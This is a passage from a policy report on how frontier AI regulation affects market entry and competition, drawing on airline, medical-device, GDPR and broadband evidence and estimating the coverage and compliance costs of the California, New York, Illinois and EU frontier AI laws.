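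Lawmakers can also raise the threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends 10^26 on the understanding that it will rise over time, so that it affects only the few companies capable of frontier training runs. However, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that compute thresholds may need very frequent updating, and a busy legislature may not keep up. A second test based on cost, like the $100 million one in SB 1047, needs less updating. At Epoch AI's rate, that sum would buy about 7 × 10^26 operations after five years.

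### Open-weight developers

An open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, are public, so anyone can run or alter it. Its developer can't see what users do with their copies, block a dangerous user or withdraw the model. A closed developer keeps the weights on its own computers and can do all three, although its safeguards sometimes fail.

*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that rules that treat developers of open and closed models alike can create "asymmetric compliance burdens". Its example is liability for whatever people produce with a model or with altered versions of it. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) raises the same objection to requiring developers to monitor users. Some duties are technically impossible to enforce. For example, a law might require a watermark, a hidden pattern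 that identifies text as machine-made, but users of an open language model can remove it, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out.

Such duties are an expense for a closed developer, but they might force an open-weight developer to stop publishing its weights. Bommasani and colleagues observe that small businesses can build products on open models, often more cheaply than on closed ones. If developers stopped releasing open models, those businesses would have to train their own or buy from closed developers that might compete with them.

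The case for treating open models strictly rests on the same loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall released weights, and puts leading closed models less than a year ahead of leading open ones on prominent tests. If an open model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer could not correct the mistake. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that publishing weights is a business decision that shouldn't excuse a company from reducing the risks. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues found little evidence that open models added much risk beyond that already posed by closed models or search engines, but models have become far more capable since.

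Whether an open-weight developer can comply with a duty depends largely on whether the duty applies before or after release. The developer can test a model before release but can't police its use afterwards. Anthropic has proposed required safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), considers this defensible in principle but says that a rich laboratory could absorb the cost more easily than a small open-source team. Testing before release is an ordinary fixed cost, which an exemption or a subsidy could reduce, but money wouldn't help an open-weight developer comply with a duty to monitor every user.

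The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation requirements. According to CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, the exemption ends once a model counts as a systemic risk, and the full obligations then apply whatever its licence. The exemption's scope is also disputed. A strict definition of open source requires developers to release their training data, and *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes that most open-weight models, including Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models, would not meet it.

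Foreign models limit what closed developers could gain from such rules. CEPS notes that Italy banned the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek within 72 hours, but people could still download the weights. If a rule discouraged American or European open-weight developers but left Chinese models available, price-conscious customers could switch to the Chinese models. In the Salop and Scheffman model, this switching corresponds to a large d, so incumbents can't raise their prices much.

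### Exempting small firms

Exempting smaller developers from a rule puts their larger rivals at a disadvantage instead. If only the largest developers have to wait three months for review, smaller ones can release models in the meantime. Open models are less than a year behind, so three months is at least a quarter of the leaders' advantage. Requiring paperwork only from the largest developers helps entrants less, because a fixed yearly cost gives an incumbent no direct reason to raise its prices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* favours reserving the heaviest duties for the largest firms, as India's data-protection law allows.

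An exemption can also discourage firms from growing past its threshold. Suppose a rule that costs $5 million to comply with applies only to firms with at least $500 million in revenue, and a firm just below that threshold keeps 10 percent of its revenue as profit. If the firm crosses it, it needs another $50 million in sales to recover the cost. It might choose to stay below the threshold, or sell itself to an incumbent that already has a compliance department.

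This probably matters less in AI than in slower industries. In April 2026 SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter. A company growing at a similar rate would have little reason to hold back to save $5 million. A $50 million duty would be a stronger deterrent, since the firm in the example would have to double its revenue to earn it back. Under a compute threshold, a firm would hold back by training a model just below the line. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to respond by auditing training records. Those audits could burden firms that the law was meant to spare.

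### Chips, data and staff

For a company that wants to build a frontier model, regulation is probably a small part of the cost of entry. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion. Two Chinese companies that disclosed their figures before listing on the stock market, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million over twelve-month periods. A rule that cost $5 million to comply with would have added about 3.5 percent to MiniMax's spending and 0.1 percent to OpenAI's.

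The final training run was only 10 to 23 percent of these totals, because developers first pay for experiments, failed ideas and models they never release. For an entrant with similar proportions, a $100 million final run would imply roughly $440 million to $1 billion in total research computing. The yearly duty and the three-month delay together cost $29 million, or 3 to 7 percent of that total. The cost of competing at the very top is also rising. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to show that the most expensive training run now costs about ten times as much as in 2023.

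Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Entrants have to bid for the rest. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* describes rising chip rental prices that push young companies into three-year contracts, a serious commitment for firms that may not survive that long.

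The need for skilled staff is another obstacle. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) lists specialised expertise, along with computing, as a reason most organisations can't build their own general-purpose models. Data can help or hinder an entrant. Hospitals and law firms hold confidential records that the large developers lack, so a newcomer with access to them might have an advantage in those fields.

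Regulatory costs can still make entry harder. Better engineering can reduce the number of chips a start-up needs for training, but it can't shorten a mandatory waiting period. Regulation can also be the largest barrier for firms that don't train frontier models. A ten-person company that adapts an open-weight model for hospitals might spend $200,000 on computing, and meeting a $5 million legal requirement would cost it 25 times as much. Whether the law covers that company probably matters far more for entry than whether OpenAI pays $5 million or $50 million to comply.

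## What did regulation do to competition in other industries?

Economists have studied how regulation affects entry in industries as different as aviation, contact lenses and phone apps. Regulators that decide which firms may compete have kept newcomers out for decades. Rules that apply to every firm have had more varied effects, and a few have made entry easier.

### Airlines and permission to compete

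From 1938 to 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled American airlines' fares and decided which routes each airline could fly between states. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) describes the law behind this system as a success for the industry, which wanted protection from competition during the Great Depression. Sixteen "trunk" airlines, which flew the main national routes, automatically kept the routes they already served. A trunk airline that wanted to fly a rival's route had to show that it would not harm the rival. New competitors usually take customers from existing ones, so this test worked against the entrants that would have been most useful to passengers.

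According to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, none of the 79 airlines that applied for trunk status after 1950 succeeded, although 86 airlines with lesser rights had joined the industry since 1938. A lack of demand does not explain this, because air travel grew more than 240-fold over the period. Mergers reduced the number of trunk airlines from sixteen to eleven. In 1958, 23 of the hundred largest city-pair markets each had one airline carrying at least 90 percent of the traffic, and another 57 each had two airlines that together carried that share.

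Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's control and often charged less. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated what the trunk airlines would have charged under looser regulation, based on the California airlines' methods. Its 1977 report, *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, puts actual fares from 1969 to 1974 at 22 to 52 percent above that estimate, costing passengers $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. GAO warned that these figures are only rough, because they assume that the trunk airlines could have become as efficient as the Californian ones.

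Much of this money never became profit, because the airlines had little freedom to cut fares and competed instead by offering more flights, many of them half empty. GAO calculated that they could have charged the lower fares and still earned an ordinary return, mainly by fitting more seats into each plane and filling more of them. The import licences Krueger studied had a similar result, since people used up the rent competing for it.

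The Civil Aeronautics Board experimented with more airline competition in 1975, and Congress ended the board's control over entry in 1978 (Library of Congress, 2022). The Federal Aviation Administration kept its separate safety powers, so Congress could open the market without loosening safety rules. That would be harder with an AI licence, because the same permission would control both safety and entry. Open entry did not guarantee many competitors. Kleit (1991), an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, reported that mergers in the mid-1980s had left about eight major airlines and raised concentration nationally, though not on individual routes.

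Most governments also require permission to start an ordinary business. *The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) counted the official steps in 85 countries and found 2 in Canada and 21 in the Dominican Republic. On average, the process took 47 working days and cost 47 percent of annual income per person. Countries with heavier requirements had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but no better products. This is only a correlation, and badly governed countries may have both more paperwork and more corruption for other reasons. The costs would also be trivial for an AI company with a billion dollars, so the study is better evidence about why governments restrict entry than about how a safety rule would affect such a company.

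### Medical devices and product approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a product may go on sale, which makes it a closer parallel to AI licensing than the airline board was. It sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers of low-risk Class I devices generally only have to register. A Class II device usually has to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, while a Class III device needs its own clinical evidence. In a survey of 204 mostly young firms, FDA requirements cost an average of $24 million for the Class II route and $75 million for Class III.

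The first company to bring a new type of device to the FDA waits longer for approval than the companies that follow it. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that pioneers spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in the approval process. This delay added at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. According to the Smith School of Business's *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, the delay equalled 16 to 21 percent of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself.

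Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they fell once the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device. In an earlier version of the study, Stern (2014) estimated that formal guidance shortened later entrants' approval times by about 40 percent. The agency probably works out what evidence to ask for while it reviews the pioneer's application, and the pioneer's rivals benefit from what it learns. Regulation can therefore put the market leader at a disadvantage, contrary to the usual account of capture.

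However, only companies that can afford to wait for approval can be pioneers. Stern found that small firms were less likely to be first in a new device market, and the earlier version of the paper estimated that financially constrained firms were 25 to 52 percent rarer among pioneers. Approval costs would explain this pattern, but so would large firms' bigger research budgets.

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared established devices that the FDA moved into a less strict class with similar devices whose classification stayed the same. For twelve types of device that moved from Class III to Class II, the number of new firms submitting products rose by 600 percent, from one per decade for each type of device to about seven. Firms with the least experience of FDA delays increased their submissions of new devices by about 850 percent, and the most experienced by about 50 percent.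 This is unusually direct evidence that familiarity with a regulator protects incumbents.

Prices did not fall after these changes. But moving lower-risk devices from Class II to Class I brought 72 percent more new firms, as measured by patents, and made medical procedures that used these devices 32 percent cheaper. The price estimate is uncertain because Rogers used a language model to match devices to procedures. When he used matches made by human coders, the price drop was less than half as large.

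More surprisingly, reports of hospitalisations linked to the devices fell by 61 to 71 percent relative to the comparison group after the move to Class I. Rogers attributes this to greater exposure to lawsuits. A company that had complied with Class II rules could often use that as a defence when an injured patient sued, and it lost the defence when the rules were removed. Two further results support his explanation. Safety improved more among large firms, which have more to lose in a lawsuit, and it did not improve after a 2015 change that affected devices without the defence.

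Looser rules may have done harm in the riskier group, where hospitalisations appeared to rise after devices moved from Class III to Class II, although the estimates varied too much to be sure. The Brookings economist Matthew Fiedler also noted the noise in the safety data in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which responded to an earlier version. Moreover, the FDA chose to reclassify devices that it already considered relatively safe.

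In some markets, stricter testing would have been better for patients. The economists Matthew Grennan and Robert Town compared the United States with Europe, which used to demand much less evidence for heart stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. Their model, summarised on an LSE blog, implies that more testing before sale would have raised the net benefit to Europeans by 3 to 7 percent. The best policy for society as a whole required trials at least 16 months longer than those under the old European rules. Longer trials delayed products, but doctors learned from them which stents worked.

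### Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, imposes duties on companies of every size that handle the personal data of people in the EU, with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue for violations. Companies don't need approval before they start.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared in a typical quarter before the GDPR took effect, compared with 600,000 in the quarter when it did. The number of new apps then fell by 47.2 percent.

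The apps that disappeared had few users and together made up about 3 percent of the market. The drop in new apps probably mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, nearly as much as entry overall. This suggests that developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so higher costs stop some very good projects along with marginal ones. The drop in entry also left the surviving apps with less competition from newcomers.

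Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had been removing outdated apps from its store at the same time. In December 2017 the company announced that it would remove apps that did not support recent versions of Android, its first removal on that scale in ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps in one day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the total number of apps in its store did not fall comparably.

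This objection seriously weakens the claim about exits. Janßen and colleagues had no group of apps that was clearly unaffected by the law. Within a year, 42 percent of apps by EU developers had disappeared, as had 38 to 50 percent of those from six countries outside the EU. They interpret this as a sign of the law's worldwide reach, but a worldwide removal of apps by Google would have produced the same pattern. Apps that asked for sensitive data were almost twice as likely to disappear within a quarter, which is consistent with both the privacy law and Google's policy of removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy.

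The evidence on new apps is better, because entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out can't explain. In a 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The GDPR probably deterred some entrants, but entry began to fall in 2017, before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues attribute this early decline to developers anticipating the law. If they are wrong, the GDPR caused less of the decline than their headline figure implies.

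A second study, *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022), examined the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. Throughout 2018, it recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for a visitor who appeared to be in France. One week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer suppliers. They tended to keep the large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. Three-quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline, which makes the law a very likely cause.

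By the end of the year, concentration in the market as a whole had returned to its pre-GDPR level. Concentration in advertising, which had risen by 25 percent, was still 6 percent above its pre-GDPR level. European regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old suppliers once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law. The GDPR also created business for suppliers of privacy-compliance tools, whose use more than doubled.

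Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites favoured large suppliers because they had better products or seemed less legally risky. This disadvantage for small suppliers differs from the fixed costs discussed in the previous section, because a small supplier could comply fully at little expense and still lose customers who did not want to take the time to check its compliance.

### Do small firms pay the most?

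Under the fixed-cost argument, compliance should take a steadily smaller share of spending as firms grow. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi and Zhang, 2022) tested this with detailed data on jobs in American workplaces, using descriptions of each occupation's tasks to estimate how much of the wage bill went on complying with government rules. The average from 2002 to 2014 was 1.34 percent. The share rose with workplace size up to about 500 employees and then fell, so medium-sized workplaces had the heaviest burden.

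One plausible reason is that many rules exempt small firms or are hard to enforce against them. But the estimate covers only employees' wages, not fees for outside lawyers, which small firms may rely on more. It also can't include firms that never started because the rules put them off. The result still matters for AI because a serious challenger to the leading developers is more likely to have 500 employees than five. A firm that size may be too large for exemptions but unable to spread its costs as widely as the leaders do.

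Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and an unusually large number of firms stay just below that size. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that the rules had the same effect on firms above the threshold as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They estimated that the rules cost the economy 3.4 percent of GDP, but would have cost only 1.3 percent if wages had been free to fall. Small firms gained, while workers lost the most, followed by large firms. The threshold thus protected small firms from larger competitors but also gave them a reason to stay small.

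Some economists think that regulation has reduced entry across the American economy. In *The Failure of Free Entry*, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019) looked at whether new firms enter the industries that investors value most highly relative to their assets, where profits should be attractive. New firms did so until the late 1990s, but the link between valuation and entry then disappeared. Gutiérrez and Philippon found that regulation and lobbying explained the change better than technology did, and that regulation held back small firms most in industries that lobbied heavily.

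Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok had reached a different conclusion a year earlier. They also compared industries by how much federal regulation they faced, and found that regulation did not explain the decline in new firms. Both studies rely on counts of regulatory text, a method that does little to distinguish rules that open a market from rules that close it, so neither is a good basis for predicting what a particular AI law would do.

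### Rules that helped new firms enter

Regulation can also make entry cheaper by giving new firms access to infrastructure they couldn't afford to build. In Britain in the early 2000s, a company that wanted to sell broadband needed a wire into each customer's home, and in most places BT, the former state monopoly, owned the only telephone line. Regulators made BT rent these lines to competitors and let them install their own equipment in its exchanges, a policy known as local loop unbundling.

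*Unbundling the Incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2015) studied the results of requiring BT to share its network with other broadband providers in the United Kingdom. Many firms entered, and at first this led more households to take up broadband, but the effect faded as the market matured. Entry also improved quality, and this improvement lasted because entrants tried to attract customers with better service than BT's. Competition from cable companies, which had built their own networks and did not have to share them, increased take-up and improved quality.

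The policy worked because the expensive part of the business was a network that already existed and that several companies could use. It also created a new subject for lobbying, because someone had to decide how much BT could charge for a line, and every dispute over that price set BT against its competitors. A price that is too low gives the owner little reason to improve the network, while one that is too high keeps new companies from entering the market.

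### How much applies to frontier AI?

Some of these results are less relevant to frontier AI developers because their capital costs are so high. One person can write a phone app, so even a modest legal bill can be enough to stop it. For a company that plans to train a frontier model, an approval process as expensive as the FDA's Class III route would add 7.5 to 17 percent to a research computing bill of $440 million to $1 billion. That is a substantial cost, but investors could probably cover it. The evidence on apps applies better to the many small companies that build products on other developers' models.

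Waiting for approval would do more damage in AI than in medicine. At the rate of decline that Ball estimates, the price of an AI capability would fall by about three-quarters during the extra 7.2 months that a device pioneer waits, and the developer could lose most of its lead over open models. The developer with the most advanced model would be the first to go through any new approval process, and its competitors would learn from its experience. Stern's result therefore suggests that an untested approval process poses a greater risk to the leading incumbents than the theory of capture implies. That risk would be much smaller once the agency had published clear guidelines.

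Airlines are a better comparison than apps in one respect, because like frontier AI developers they were few and needed a great deal of capital. Passengers still faced a closed market, and capital was clearly not the only barrier, since 79 would-be trunk airlines applied to enter and failed. The lesson applies most directly to a regulator that can refuse an entrant because the market already has enough firms or an incumbent would suffer. An AI agency that judged only whether a model was safe would have less power to protect incumbents, though it might still do so by asking for evidence that only they could produce.

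AI customers could behave in almost the same way as the websites Johnson studied, because that behaviour depends on the customer's fear of legal trouble rather than the supplier's costs. A hospital that is unsure whether it is liable for an AI model's mistakes may choose a famous developer over a cheaper newcomer. Clear rules about who is responsible could reduce the famous developer's advantage.

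Rogers's finding that lighter regulation made devices safer is a poor guide to new AI models. He estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to the less strict Class II made safety worse until the type had been in use for about 30 years. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold was 63 years. By then, manufacturers and regulators knew how the devices failed. Developers often replace frontier models within months, and a large enough accident could bankrupt even a rich developer, which would weaken the threat of lawsuits. His results fit better with strict review at first and a plan to relax it as evidence accumulates.

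Unbundling might help with computing power, since many developers can share a data centre. But British broadband entrants used lines that BT had already laid, while AI developers compete for scarce chips. If a government reserved some chips for start-ups, other customers would have to go without until manufacturers produced more.

Regulation's effect on entry will also be hard to measure in frontier AI because there are so few developers. Rogers could compare dozens of device types, and Janßen and colleagues had millions of apps. If an AI law discouraged two serious challengers in ten years, the loss might be large, but no statistical test could distinguish the law's effect from bad luck or a shortage of chips.

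## Which developers do today's frontier AI laws cover, and at what cost?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws regulating developers of the most capable AI models. None of the three state laws requires official approval before a company releases a model, and their most expensive duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU law has no revenue threshold, and its computing-power threshold is a tenth of the states', so it covers more companies, including some young ones.

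### The three state laws

California's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so reasoning models are less likely to fall below the threshold than under older rules. The definition doesn't mention failed training runs or the computation used to generate training data, two of the uncertainties Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out.

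A frontier developer counts as "large" if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of any company that controls it or that it controls. A laboratory that sells nothing is therefore large if its parent company's revenue exceeds that amount, while an independent start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has little revenue is not.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. It must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, for example if it loses control of a model and someone is hurt. It must also not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or punish safety staff who report dangers.

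Large developers have to do much more. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must follow their framework, review it every year, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally about every three months. Only large developers face the law's fines, which can reach $1 million per violation.

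New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the same two thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it exempts universities in the state when they do academic research.

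Illinois used the same thresholds in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer is complying (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The first audits are due in 2028, and a company that becomes a large developer after that has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. Fines in New York and Illinois go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

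From January 2027, a large developer may not build or run a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has filed its ownership and contact details and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. This requirement is a little like a licence, though the filing rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* don't let the agency reject a developer because its model seems dangerous or the market already has enough competitors. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of annual revenue for any company the rule covers.

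The state laws also suit open-weight developers better than some of the proposals described earlier. They don't require anyone to monitor what users do with downloaded copies, and the period for reporting an incident starts only when the developer learns of it.

### The EU law and the American draft

The EU AI Act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, whatever its size. A provider must document the model, summarise its training data, adopt a copyright policy and tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do. The Act partly exempts open-source models, and its preamble calls for simpler ways for small firms to comply.

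The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The provider must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, according to *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet these duties. Those that don't must prove their compliance in some other way, which may take more work.

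A developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can still argue that the model is safe. The European Commission makes the final decision, and the full duties continue to apply if it rejects the argument, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, a power with no equivalent in the state laws. European officials therefore have more discretion than state officials, and a developer below the threshold can't be certain that it will stay exempt.

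The federal draft discussed earlier, the Great American AI Act, comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that its frontier rules would apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and carry a penalty of $1 million per violation. In July 2026, Bullock wrote that the sponsors had not yet introduced the bill.

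| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Time to report an incident | Outside audit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | 15 days | Optional | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours | Optional | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Same as California | 72 hours | Every year | Filing and fee from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
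| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or of models the Commission designates | 2 to 10 days for the main types of incident, under the code | Not required by the Act itself | In force; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Reports go to a federal AI office | Regular, by licensed auditors | Discussion draft as of July 2026 |

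### How many companies are covered?

A reasonable estimate is that the state laws cover five to ten developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the most likely candidates. Nobody has published an official list of covered developers, although New York and Illinois will have to name the large developers that file with them. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* puts the number at "only a handful". *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025) reports that the Commerce Department under President Biden expected a proposed reporting rule for advanced models and large computing clusters to affect between zero and 15 companies.

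Even without the revenue test, the threshold of 10^26 operations would cover few start-ups today, because few could afford a training run that large. Such a run would cost $120 million to $560 million, while MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers discussed earlier, probably spent no more than about $50 million each on their final training runs.

The EU threshold is much easier to reach. At the same prices, 10^25 operations cost $12 million to $56 million, so a company like MiniMax or Z.ai could well cross it. The accounting firm EY (2025) lists OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as likely to have the extra EU duties. Mistral is far smaller than the other four. If computing keeps getting cheaper at the rate Epoch AI estimates, a run of that size will cost $2 million to $8 million in five years.

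Both groups will grow. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations by June 2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI expects about 200 models above 10^26 by 2030. If each developer makes five to ten of them, 20 to 40 companies will have built such models. Those with less than $500 million in revenue would have only the lighter duties under the state laws.

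California may change its thresholds before then. The Department of Technology must make the first of its yearly recommendations by January 1, 2027, and must consider whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will cover it. The statute also states that smaller companies' models may become dangerous enough to need further legislation, so the exemption for small firms may not be permanent.

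### What does compliance cost?

Published estimates of compliance costs are scarce, and most predate the laws. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, estimated the cost of a strict version of the EU rules that the European Parliament had proposed. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. The group used this result to argue for stricter rules, though it says it chose assumptions likely to overstate the cost.

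If the total investment in a frontier model is $440 million to $1 billion, as the earlier estimate of research computing suggests, those percentages come to between $300,000 and $13 million. The state laws count a company as large only if its revenue exceeds $500 million, so even $13 million is less than 3 percent of a large company's revenue.

The Commerce Department estimated a lower burden for its proposed rule, which would have required quarterly reports on advanced models and large computing clusters. It expected companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. That is about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 hours each if there were only five. At $100.61 an hour, the rate a California study used for lawyers, 1,000 hours would cost about $100,000.

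Three industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 per company each year. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer. ChatGPT's estimate for the first year was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. These answers are weak evidence because the chatbots had no records of how long compliance had taken anyone, and Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic".

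The state laws require more than quarterly reports, so complying with them probably costs more than the Commerce Department's figure. Suppose a company just over the revenue threshold hires 20 people at $400,000 each to write its framework, assess risks and deal with officials, and also pays $2 million for an audit. These figures are invented and meant to be high. The total, $10 million a year, is 2 percent of the company's revenue and 2 to 8 percent of the cost of one training run of 10^26 operations. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the same $10 million would be 0.05 percent of revenue.

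The smaller company's disadvantage may be larger than these percentages, because the leading developers already had voluntary safety frameworks, which California's legislature describes as an industry best practice, before the laws required them. Those developers pay mainly for extra reporting, while a newcomer that passes $500 million has to build the whole system. But only a fragile business would fail because of this cost, and the newcomer's investors would have known about the threshold in advance.

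The agencies' fees could matter to smaller developers, depending on how the states divide them. New York and Illinois will charge each large developer a "pro rata" share of their costs, but the fee provisions don't specify what the share is based on. If an office costs $10 million a year and ten developers split it equally, a company with $500 million in revenue pays $1 million, the same as Google. If they pay in proportion to revenue, the smaller company pays a tiny fraction of that. The difference is small for Google, but the smaller company might save enough to justify hiring a lobbyist.

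### Costs that reach start-ups

The state laws impose no direct cost on most American start-ups. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only uses, hosts or builds on other developers' models is not a frontier developer in New York. California's definition depends on how much computing power the developer itself has used, so a ten-person firm that adapts an open-weight model for hospitals doesn't take on the original developer's duties.

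A start-up that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish the short report, but it can include the information in the technical document that usually accompanies a new model. If it doesn't, the state cannot fine it under the provisions for large developers. Preparing to report incidents and protect whistleblowers will require some legal advice, a very small expense for a company that can spend at least $120 million on a training run.

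Start-ups may also pay for compliance through their suppliers' prices. If a developer with $25 billion in revenue spends $13 million on compliance and passes it all on to customers, its prices rise by about 0.05 percent. A start-up that spends $1 million a year on access to the developer's models then pays an extra $520.

Contracts are more likely to cause problems for small suppliers. According to National Law Review, audits, disclosures and reporting deadlines will probably change how companies write contracts with AI suppliers and check them before buying. A developer that must report incidents within 72 hours will want its customers to report problems quickly, and a hospital may start asking every AI supplier for the kind of audit that Illinois requires only from the largest. A small supplier could lose the sale even though these laws don't cover it, much as small advertising suppliers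 lost customers after the GDPR. No one has measured this effect yet, and the Illinois audits don't start until 2028.

Some provisions help start-ups. The EU requires providers to tell companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations, which a small company might otherwise struggle to find out. California's law includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access, but that part takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

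The EU law places the greatest direct burden on start-ups that train their own models. They have documentation and copyright duties from the beginning and may face the systemic-risk duties before they have much revenue. At The Future Society's upper figure, a company that invested $50 million in a model subject to the systemic-risk duties would pay $670,000. That is affordable, but the company could end up hiring one or two fewer engineers.

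### Different rules in different states

State laws on frontier models are unusually alike, though large developers often complain about a patchwork of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model with the same definitions and thresholds, whereas Levi and colleagues call the same laws an emerging patchwork. The laws still differ in ways that a lawyer preparing compliance documents has to care about but an economist could ignore.

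A developer can handle most differences between the state laws by following the strictest rule everywhere. If it reports incidents within 72 hours, it also meets California's 15-day deadline. It still has to send reports to different agencies and renew its filing every year in Illinois but every two years in New York. If this duplication takes five extra employees at $400,000 each, it costs $2 million a year. That is 0.4 percent of revenue for the smallest covered company and 0.01 percent for one with $20 billion in revenue.

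Avoiding these states would cost far more. Lawmakers estimate that the three account for about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The differences among state laws could grow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and only the Michigan bill would require outside audits. California and Illinois have at least prevented their cities and counties from adding such rules.

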